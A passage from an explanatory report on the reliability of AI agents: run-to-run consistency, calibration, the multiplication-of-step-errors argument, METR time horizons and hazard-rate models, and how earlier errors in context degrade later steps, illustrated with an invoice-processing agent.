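where group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ results, $\bar{c}_b$ is their average confidence, and $\bar{y}_b$ is the share that were correct.

Discrimination measures whether an agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. An invoice agent that gives every draft 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the bookkeeper can't use its confidence to decide which drafts to check.

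Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially in Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models are worse. The most accurate agent on the tracker, with 80.0% accuracy, has a discrimination score of only 0.54. Its average confidence may be useful for planning, but a company could not use its confidence in individual results to decide which ones need a human check.

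Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser's team suggests that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs can differ more. This is plausible, but the team did not test it. The finding also comes from only two benchmarks, each run with one scaffold.

### Models from the second half of 2026

Newer models' results still vary widely from run to run. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports eight runs per task on financial auditing, and *OpenGameEval* (2026) reports sixteen on programming inside a game engine. The table also includes the two agents from February for comparison.

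| Model | Source | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | Bjarnason and colleagues | 34% | 53% | 16% |
| Devstral-2 | Bjarnason and colleagues | 64% | 76% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5 | *OpenGameEval* | 66% | 80% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | *FinancialAuditBench* | 69% | 85% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | *FinancialAuditBench* | 66% | 82% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | *FinancialAuditBench* | 44% | 63% | 20% |
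| GPT-6 Astra | *FinancialAuditBench* | 44% | 72% | 16% |

Devstral-2 and Claude Fable 5 were tested on different tasks, so their similar figures do not mean that the two models are equally good. Benchmark designers choose tasks that current models sometimes fail, and results can vary on those tasks. If every model solved every task in every run, there would be no gap between pass@5 and pass^5.

No model is the most consistent on every kind of task. GPT-6 Astra was much less consistent than Claude Opus 5.5 on the auditing tasks, but more consistent on the coding tasks of *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, where it earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 still earned full credit at least once on more of the coding tasks (47 compared with 36). A company choosing a model therefore has to measure consistency on its own kind of work.

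Two results from late 2026 conflict with the finding that larger models are often less consistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents that look for the root cause of a failure, running each case three times. Replacing a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, mainly made the results more consistent. The share of cases solved in some runs but not in others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%, while the share solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 points.

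The other result comes from *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), which tested agents that analyze financial data and decide whether it contains a real pattern. Two runs on exactly the same data reached different conclusions 12% of the time with Anthropic's Opus, 15% with Sol and 20% with Terra. The much smaller Qwen3-32B was far less consistent. Where the data contained a weak pattern, its three runs all agreed on only 15% of the samples. Even 12% is high for a scientific conclusion, since a researcher who ran the agent only once would not see the disagreement.

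Most of the variation may come from a minority of tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes five runs of a Claude Sonnet model on 87 tasks. Results varied on about a quarter of the tasks and hardly at all on the typical task. But of the 24 tasks the agent passed at least once, it passed only 12 in all five runs.

### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable. An agent that solves every task is consistent, and it can truthfully state 100% confidence each time. On this view, developers should focus on making models more capable, and consistency will follow.

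Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic tasks. They expect models to keep falling short because researchers design harder benchmarks as models improve. Below perfect accuracy, two agents with the same score can behave very differently. One may fail on the same tasks in every run, so engineers can identify and exclude them, while the other may fail on different tasks each time. An agent can also do well on a benchmark and then fail when a user words the same request differently.

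Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same average success rate but differ greatly in how many tasks they solve every time, which supports the reply. The results for Luna and Sol support the objection, because the stronger model's advantage was mostly greater consistency. The point about harder benchmarks also has little bearing on a company that uses an agent for a fixed job, such as processing invoices. The invoices do not get harder every year, so the agent may eventually become accurate enough that consistency needs no separate attention. The company would still have to run the agent repeatedly to find out whether it was that accurate.

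### Benefits of variation

Retrying a failed task is useful when an agent's results vary from run to run. Agent B solves most of the tasks it failed the first time, while agent A gains nothing from a second attempt. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of retries on 106 long tasks in business software, most of which take over 100 steps. For four models, the best of three attempts scored about 8 points higher than a single attempt, with partial credit for unfinished work. The benchmark was still far from solved, as the best model fully completed only 3.8% of the tasks in a single attempt.

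Random sampling can also help on the first attempt. In nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of Bjarnason and colleagues' tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Temperature made no significant difference for Devstral-2. An engineer who sets the temperature to 0 for consistency may therefore get an agent that fails more often and whose results still vary from run to run.

Retries help only if someone can recognize which attempt succeeded or combine the answers, for example by majority vote. The attempts must also leave no lasting effects. If the invoice agent posts a payment in each of four attempts, the supplier is paid four times. Retries also do not help with tasks that an agent never solves. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested 13 agents on analytical tasks and found one group of tasks on which failures kept recurring. Eleven of the agents did not solve a single task in that group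 on all three attempts.

Some jobs call for variety. A brainstorming tool that suggested the same ideas every time would score high on consistency but be of little use. Rabanser's team acknowledges this and advises users to leave out measures that conflict with their goals.

### Different paths to the same result

Many differences between runs do no harm. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) covers 1,140 runs of six older models on 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and sending an email. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequences of tools scored 0.87 and the arguments (the details the agent passes to each tool) 0.69. The final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

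Differences in the arguments had no significant relationship with success. For example, an agent might search for "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another and find the same person. But runs failed more often when the sequence of tools varied more. Where the sequences were most alike, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where they were less alike.

Yagubyan suggests comparing an agent's first two tool calls with those of a reference run and flagging any difference, because 60% of first differences appeared in those two calls. But even the hard tasks took only about three calls on average, so most differences had to appear early. The scoring also counted a run as wrong if it skipped a required tool, so the link between tool sequences and success comes partly from the scoring itself. Differences in arguments alone can also do harm, as when an invoice agent drafts a payment of €65,000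 instead of €6,500.

Ambiguous requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", led to more variation than clear ones. Arguments scored 0.52 for consistency on ambiguous requests and 0.72 on the other tasks. The choice of model made no significant difference to the consistency of arguments, so making a request clearer may improve it more than switching models.

To decide which differences matter, an engineer can use process equivalence, a standard from Mandl and colleagues that treats two results as equivalent if they agree on every property that later steps use. The engineer has to list these properties before the run, so that nobody can dismiss an inconvenient difference as irrelevant afterwards.

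Their example is a coding agent that must make a payment system reject invalid IBANs (international bank account numbers). In one run, the agent writes the check directly and the code passes all the tests. In another, it structures the code differently, but the code behaves the same way and also passes, so the two results are equivalent. In a third, it uses an outside software library that the company has not approved. This code may work just as well, but using only approved libraries is on the list of properties, so the difference counts and the company rejects the result.

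The method depends on the list being complete, and Mandl and colleagues have not yet tested it in practice. In their example, the requirement does not specify whether the system should accept IBANs typed in lowercase, so one run could produce a program that accepts them and another a program that rejects them. Both would pass the tests, and the comparison would treat them as equivalent, even though some customers could pay with only one of them.

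## The argument that small errors multiply over many steps

Long tasks fail more often than short ones, and a simple multiplication offers one explanation. If an agent carries out each step correctly with probability $p$, and the task needs $n$ correct steps in a row, the whole task succeeds with probability

$$p \times p \times \dots \times p = p^n.$$

The computer scientist Yann LeCun made a well-known version of this argument in 2023, and *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses similar assumptions. Suppose the invoice agent gets each of its twenty steps right 98% of the time. Then it gets about a third of its invoices wrong, since $0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$.

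### The horizon formula

The same equation gives the longest task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate $s$. Setting $p^n = s$ and taking logarithms of both sides gives $n \ln p = \ln s$, so the horizon length is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For a 50% success rate and a step accuracy of 99%, this is $0.693 / 0.01005$, or about 69 steps.

| Step accuracy | Success on a 20-step task | 50% horizon (steps) | 80% horizon (steps) |
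|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7 | 2 |
| 95% | 36% | 14 | 4 |
| 98% | 67% | 34 | 11 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 | 223 |

People usually cite the formula as a reason for pessimism about long tasks. An agent with 99% step accuracy would do very well on a short test but would complete a 500-step task less than 1% of the time.

Sinha and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the same formula, that progress on long tasks can continue without slowing while scores on short tests seem to level off. When $p$ is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly $0.69/(1-p)$, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can manage. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point on a test of single steps but makes the horizon about ten times as long. A horizon of 32 steps requires a step accuracy of 97.9%, 64 steps requires 98.9%, and 128 steps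 requires 99.5%, so each doubling takes about half the improvement of the one before.

They had models look up numbers and keep a running total, and counted how many steps each could carry out in a single response. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps, and the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4, completed 432. By the formula, this gap corresponds to a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points in step accuracy, with both models above 99.8%.

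The formula assumes that every step is necessary, step accuracy is constant, errors are independent, and no error is repaired. None of these assumptions holds exactly for real agents, and some departures from them make the formula's result too high while others make it too low.

### Steps that don't matter

If every step is necessary, any mistake makes the task fail. But an invoice agent that compares the quantities incorrectly at step 13 may still pay the right amount if the supplier delivered exactly what it billed. If five of the twenty steps don't affect the payment for a routine invoice, the success rate at 98% per step is $0.98^{15}$, or 74%.

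An agent may also take many more actions than a task requires. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures a task's length by the smallest number of actions an ideal agent would need. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, takes eight. If an agent clicks fifty times to do this, the task is still short, and putting $n = 50$ into the formula would treat the agent's inefficiency as part of the task.

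### A few hard steps

Accuracy can vary widely from step to step. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested this with two puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of $n$ pieces swap places on a one-dimensional board, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. The prompt contained the winning strategy, so the model only had to execute it. A separate model call made each move and received only the current position, not the earlier moves.

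On Tower of Hanoi, the o4-mini model had an error rate of at most 8% on every move, for puzzles of up to 12 disks. On Checkers Jumping, its error rate was close to zero for most moves but above 50% for a few once $n$ reached 12. GPT-5.2 also had some hard moves at $n = 15$. The hard moves largely differed between models, so they don't seem to be inherently hard.

Pushkin and Abbé also had the models answer each step several times and take a vote. This works when errors are rare and random, but on a hard step the model gives the same wrong answer most of the time, so adding votes makes that answer more likely to win. With voting, GPT-5.2 never solved the 255-move puzzle but solved the 288-move puzzle in 96% of its runs. No constant $p$ can produce this result, because $p^n$ never rises as $n$ grows.

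Uneven accuracy lowers the success rate even if the average stays the same. Suppose the invoice agent gets 19 steps right every time and one step, identifying the currency, right 60% of the time. Its average step accuracy is still 98%, but it now processes only 60% of invoices correctly instead of 67%. This agent is much easier to improve, though, because fixing the currency step fixes every failure, whereas an agent with a 2% error rate at every step needs work on all twenty.

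### Steps that get harder in longer tasks

The same step can also become less reliable when it is part of a longer task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed this with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one number from a list and adds another. A model attempted each of 100 problems eight times in a 24-step version and eight times in a 48-step version. The first 24 steps were the same in both versions.

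Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version of the task and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. If step accuracy were constant, it would have done equally well in both. In a repeat with other problems and settings, steps 19 to 24 went wrong 1.8% of the time when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% of the time when it continued to step 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps.

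Longer lists in the prompt caused most of the drop for the first model and about half of it for the second. The lists added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B, far short of the lengths at which researchers usually look for long-context problems. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to the level of a short task.

An engineer who tests each step separately and multiplies the results may therefore overestimate the overall success rate. Pushkin and Abbé note that earlier researchers found the same discrepancy in factual questions and mathematics, where it is known as the compositionality gap. Zhao's experiments used two fairly small models on one kind of arithmetic, so they show that the premise can fail but don't establish the size of the error for a typical agent. An agent's earlier mistakes can also lower its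 step accuracy, an effect called self-conditioning, which the next section covers.

### Errors that cluster on certain tasks

Multiplying probabilities is valid only if the chance of an error at one step does not depend on what happened at the others. But errors often share a cause. For example, a badly scanned invoice makes the supplier's name, the date and the total all harder to read.

Suppose 90% of invoices are clean and the agent never makes a mistake on them. The other 10% are bad scans, and on those it gets each step wrong 20% of the time. The average error rate per step is still 2%. But the agent completes all the clean invoices and fails on nearly all the bad scans, so its overall success rate is about 90%, compared with 67% if the same errors were spread evenly across all invoices.

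Differences between tasks therefore raise the average success rate, but differences between the steps of one task lower it. In the repeated runs in the previous section, models such as Claude Opus 5 solved many tasks every time and failed many others every time, which suggests that failures often cluster in particular tasks.

### Repair

The assumption that errors are never corrected conflicts most clearly with how agents work, because an agent can notice a failed search or an error message and try something else.

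If the agent catches and fixes a share $r$ of its errors, its effective step accuracy is

$$p_{\text{eff}} = 1-(1-p)(1-r).$$

If an agent gets each step right with probability $p = 0.98$ and repairs a fraction $r = 0.8$ of its errors, its effective error rate falls to one fifth, from $0.02$ to $0.02 \times 0.2 = 0.004$. The invoice task then succeeds with probability $0.996^{20}$, or about 92%. The 50% horizon, the number of steps at which the chance of success drops to one half, grows from 34 to 173.

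This calculation assumes that checking never does harm. If the agent also wrongly changes 1% of the steps that were already right, its effective step accuracy is $0.98 \times 0.99 + 0.02 \times 0.8 = 0.986$, and its success rate is only 76%. This is a real risk, since *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information. A repair must also come in time. An agent that discovers at step 20 that it misread the currency can stop the payment only if it has not yet gone out.

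Repair can even overcome hard steps. Making each move in a separate call protects a model from its earlier mistakes, but it also keeps later moves from revealing them. Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, is a compromise. When several answers for a move disagree, the model plans eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one. The scaffold compares the plans' answers for the disputed move and continues until one has a clear lead. On the Checkers Jumping puzzle with $n = 13$, o4-mini never succeeded with ordinary voting but succeeded in 76% of runs with LEAD.

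### METR's time horizons

Most real tasks don't come with a step count, so testing the formula on them requires another measure of length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the time a human expert needs. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organization runs an agent about six times on each task and fits a curve that relates success to human time. The curve has the form

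$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. Neither number is the time an agent can work on its own, and agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people.

According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The 80% horizon was about one fifth as long, which is typical. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons.

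By early 2026, the horizons were much longer and much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the earlier ratio still held, its 80% horizon would be 2 to 3 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

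One cause of the uncertainty is a shortage of long tasks. The suite that METR released in January 2026 has 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of those. Small choices in the analysis also matter more when models solve nearly everything. In 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time barely changed. An update in November 2026 added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

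The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons matters to anyone who relies on an agent's output. An agent with a two-hour horizon at 50% success fails half of its two-hour tasks, and GPT-5 reached 80% success only on tasks of less than half an hour. Both horizons have grown at about the same rate, so the 80% horizon reaches a given length some time after the 50% horizon does. For a gap of 5.5 times, that delay is about two and a half doublings, which is 17 months at the 2025 paper's doubling time of about 7 months, or 10 months if the horizon doubles every 4.

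Even an 80% success rate is low for paying invoices. METR does not publish a 99% time horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

### Ord's half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the multiplication argument to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Success then falls like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample:

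$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

The half-life $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. The half-life model is $p^n$ with minutes in place of steps. Under this model, GPT-5's half-life of 137 minutes implies a failure rate of about 0.5% per minute.

Under this model, the way a task is divided doesn't change the predicted success rate. An agent with a half-life of 60 minutes completes a 10-minute task 89% of the time, and six of these in a row 50% of the time, the same as one 60-minute task. The model also implies that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, since $2^{-t/h} = 0.8$ when $t = 0.32h$. This can be tested against METR's data.

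The measured 80% horizons are shorter than the half-life model predicts. The table compares that model for GPT-5 with a curve of METR's form that passes through GPT-5's measured 50% and 80% horizons.

| Human time for the task | Half-life model | Curve through both horizons |
|---|---|---|
| 17 minutes | 92% | 84% |
| 34 minutes | 84% | 76% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 25% | 36% |
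| 9 hours 8 minutes | 6% | 24% |

The agent does worse than the model predicts on short tasks and better on long ones. This is the pattern that led Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to withdraw the constant rate in 2026. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next minute for an agent that has not failed yet, and Ord now thinks that it falls as a task goes on. The evidence came from a reanalysis by Hamilton, who replaced the half-life curve with a more flexible one, the Weibull curve:

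$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale. With $\kappa = 1$ the hazard rate is constant, and with $\kappa < 1$ it falls over time. Hamilton estimated $\kappa$ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, which would make the 80% horizon 3.5 to 6.6 times shorter than the 50% horizon.

### Whether the risk of failure really falls

Zhao argues that these curves cannot show what happens within a task, because they compare different tasks. Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 8 hours. The agent would complete 58% of one-hour tasks and 45% of two-hour tasks. A constant rate fitted to the one-hour tasks would predict only 34% for the two-hour ones. Judging only by the averages, the risk of failure would seem to fall as the agent works, though it is constant within every task.

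Zhao proves that this problem is general. METR's curve is compatible with either a constant or a rising hazard rate within each task whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizons meet this condition.

Repeated runs provide some of the missing information. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, two runs of the same task would both succeed 25% of the time. With the split METR found, and a 50% chance on the mixed tasks, both runs would succeed about 42% of the time. So tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty, as Zhao's explanation requires.

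Zhao then used the agreement between runs to estimate how the hazard changes within tasks. None of the main analyses found evidence that it falls. The estimates pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models in METR's older data, and for three of the five that could be tested in the newer data. But when Zhao used only newer tasks that METR had timed on people, the result was inconclusive for all ten leading models. The estimates also assume that the start of a long task is as hard as a short task, and Zhao's arithmetic experiment found this to be false for two models. It is therefore still unclear whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work.

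Other researchers doubt that a long task is best understood as a chain of equal pieces. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes treating human time as a difficulty rating, like a chess player's rating, and argues that this explains the data about as well as the chain model does. In its simplest form, an agent with strength $h$ completes a task of difficulty $t$ with probability $h/(h+t)$. This makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is closer to METR's measurements than Ord's prediction of a third. On this view, a ten-hour task is hard because of its overall difficulty, not because it contains more chances to make a mistake. METR's choice of tasks fits this view better than it fits Ord's, since METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because nobody needs to solve them in sequence.

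Human completion time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a fixed relationship between the two. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If each minute carried the same risk of error, a 30-minute task would be clearly harder than a 2-minute one.

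### A result that fits without confirming the formula

Engineers often use the formula to explain why an agent did badly, as Narasimhan (2026) does in *Less Is More*. The study compared three ways of using a language model to answer questions about source code with Joern, a program that analyzes code. In the first, the model wrote a query in Joern's own language. In the second, it filled in a short form with fixed fields, and ordinary code turned the form into a query. In the third, an agent called analysis tools in a loop of up to ten steps. The study ran each design three times on each of 20 tasks.

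With Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model from 2024, the form gave the right result in 58.3% of attempts, direct queries in 43.3%, and the agent in 25.0%. On average, the agent took 4.8 steps and used eight times as many tokens as the form. Narasimhan points out that 90% accuracy per step would give an overall success rate of about 59%, which he considers consistent with the agent's poor results.

However, the study did not measure step accuracy, and 59% is far above the 25% the agent achieved. A 25% success rate would require a step accuracy of about 75%. For any success rate, there is a value of $p$ between 0 and 1 that reproduces it, so finding one that fits does not show that errors multiplied. Narasimhan acknowledges that the explanation is "structural rather than experimentally isolated".

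The results also suggest other causes of failure. In 8 of its 60 attempts, the agent reached the limit of ten steps without giving an answer. In others, it found the right result but misreported it in its final message. It solved 4 of the 20 tasks in all three attempts and 14 in none. If every attempt had an independent 25% chance of success, the expected numbers would be about 0.3 tasks solved in all three attempts and 8 in none. Running the model at temperature 0 explains part of this difference because it makes repeated attempts more alike, but the pattern looks more like a set of tasks the agent can't do than like random slips.

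A better test would measure how often the agent gets each step right, use that to predict its success rate on the whole task, and compare the prediction with the actual rate over complete runs. It would also vary the number of steps while keeping the type of step the same.

### Using the formula as a baseline

The formula is most useful as a prediction to compare with real results. Suppose separate tests show that the invoice agent gets each step right 98% of the time, so the formula predicts a success rate of 67%. If complete runs succeed 80% of the time, the agent may be repairing about 45% of its errors. Alternatively, some steps may not matter, or the errors may cluster on a few difficult invoices.

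If complete runs succeed only 50% of the time, the steps are less reliable in combination than alone. Wang and colleagues describe an extreme case: an agent controlling a simulated robot reliably moves a single block but fails completely when the task requires three steps in sequence. The formula would predict 73% success over three steps even if each step succeeded only 90% of the time. Web-browsing agents can handle a similar number of steps, so no single step limit applies to every kind of work. In more than 3,100 trajectories, the team found that planning mistakes and forgotten information became the dominant causes of failure as tasks grew longer. A fixed error rate per step cannot represent a bad plan, which may cause every later step to fail even if the agent executes each one perfectly.

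An engineer can distinguish these explanations by recording the first step that goes wrong in each run. If most first errors occur at the currency step, that step needs work. If first errors become more frequent toward the end of long runs, the length of the task or the contents of the context may be responsible. Final success rates alone can't show the difference. Chen and colleagues still list as an open question whether any general theory can predict how reliably agents complete long tasks.

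## How one error makes later errors more likely

The formula $p^n$ assumes that a mistake at one step does not affect the accuracy of the next. In practice, an early error can affect later steps through the context, the work itself, or a false belief.

Suppose the invoice agent misreads a date at step 3. The wrong date stays in the context for every later step. If the agent instead swaps two bank accounts in the company's supplier list and saves the file, the next run starts from an incorrect list, even though its new context contains no trace of the mistake. An agent can also decide early on that a supplier is American, then assume that a Canadian address on the invoice belongs to a branch office. It then treats a clue that could have corrected the mistake as support for it.

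All of these can happen in a single run, but they need different repairs. Starting a new session clears a misread date from the context, but it doesn't fix the supplier list.

### Mistakes that stay in the context

Self-conditioning is a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues introduced the term in September 2025 and measured the effect with the running-total task from the previous section, this time spread over many turns. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to the total. The prompt supplied the knowledge the model needed and the words supplied the plan, so the model only had to carry out the plan.

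They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the total correctly, even if the old total was wrong. For example, if the total should be 30 but the model has written 20, and the next word is worth 5, 25 counts as correct. One early mistake therefore does not make every later turn count as an error.

All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

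Either the growing context or the accumulating mistakes could have caused this decline. To separate the two, the team replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at turn 1, so length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, although the number of turns stayed the same, and this additional drop is self-conditioning.

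Larger models coped better with long histories, but not with errors in them. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Sinha's team suggests that this comes from the same ability that lets a model learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. A model that continues patterns well will also continue a pattern of wrong sums. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

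Self-conditioning starts only after the first mistake, so it makes failed runs worse but does not change the share of runs that contain no errors. Suppose the invoice agent has a 2% error rate until its first mistake and a 20% error rate afterwards. It still completes 67% of its twenty-step runs without a mistake ($0.98^{20}$). But a run that goes wrong now contains about 3 errors on average, compared with 1.2 if the rate had stayed at 2%, so an engineer repairing it has more errors to find.

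Keeping a running total is much simpler than most tasks agents do. To look for the effect in more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues reviewed failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online store, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These percentages are weak evidence because they depend on the team's reading of the annotations, and an agent may repeat a failed search only because it has no better idea.

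### Reasoning models and wrong drafts

Reasoning models were largely unaffected by self-conditioning in the running-total task. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Thinking also let models add far more numbers in a single response. In 2025, DeepSeek-V3 managed only a handful without it, while R1, its thinking counterpart, managed over 100.

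Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct results, which may weaken the model's tendency to continue whatever pattern the context contains. The scaffold also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked out each new turn independently. In the reasoning the team inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

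Later work shows that this protection has limits. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. Each prompt included zero, one or two wrong draft solutions. They instructed the models to check each draft before writing a new solution. The table gives the average accuracy of five of the models over four mathematics competitions.

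| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% | 83% |
| Nemotron-32B | 76% | 62% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% | 21% |

The two commercial models lost only 2 to 3 points, while the open-weight models lost much more. With 10 to 21 problems per competition, a difference of 2 to 3 points could be partly chance. The drafts came from three of the open-weight models, so GPT-5 was given other models' mistakes, which may be easier to reject than its own.

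The wrong drafts also affected how the models tried to solve the problem. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24, such as 1 × 2 × 3 × 4. Each expression has a tree structure, so Cheng's team could count the changes needed to turn one into another. After reading a wrong draft, the models wrote solutions that were closer to it in structure than those they wrote without one.

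Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not stop accuracy from falling on most of the tests. In runs where the model itself had correctly rejected the draft, the Nemotron models recovered and sometimes did better than without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B, however, remained far below its normal accuracy in such runs, so recognizing an error does not always remove its influence.

The two studies' findings are compatible because the models had different kinds of material in their contexts. In Sinha's study, the thinking models' context contained a list of earlier totals, and each new turn required only a lookup and an addition. In Cheng's study, the context contained whole solutions to hard problems, with an approach the models could copy. An agent's context is usually more like the one in Cheng's study, since it contains plans, failed attempts and explanations as well as results.

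Earlier errors can also hurt a model on problems it normally gets right. *Pigeonholing* (2026) had models attempt each problem 50 times with and without earlier wrong answers in the conversation. If errors only affected problems on which a model was already unsure, the problems it normally solved most reliably would still be the ones it solved most reliably after errors. This was largely true for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose results with and without two earlier wrong answers had a correlation of 0.73. For GPT-4.1 the correlation was only 0.13, too weak to distinguish from chance, so its usual success on a spatial reasoning problem gave little indication of how it would do after two mistakes.

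### Hallucinations that snowball

One error can also lead to others within a single answer. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues described how hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, can snowball. After giving a wrong answer, a model may make more false statements to support it. For example, a model that wrongly denies that a number is prime may then invent factors for it. Its first answer is already part of the context when it writes the explanation.

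A newer experiment suggests that models often recover from such errors, at least when they can reason step by step. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) started from a model's correct multi-step answers. The experimenters made one step wrong, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. The model corrected the error in about 27% of cases and reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45%. In the remaining 28%, the error led to a wrong answer. These shares depend on how the results are sorted, and a first count using fixed rules put the last group at 43%.

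So a false step doesn't always make the rest of the answer wrong. But 28% is a high failure rate for questions that the model had just answered correctly. The experimenters also chose the errors, and a model may find its own mistakes harder to detect, because whatever caused them may still affect it when it checks.

An earlier answer can also influence the answer to a different question. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) placed a "Yes" or "No" in the model's previous turn, for instance as the reply to "Is chess a game?", and measured how this shifted the probability of each answer to a second question. The conversation contained no instruction to be consistent. If an agent approves or rejects a series of invoices in the same conversation, such a shift could make its verdict on one invoice depend partly on its verdict on the previous one.

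### Damage that builds up in a document

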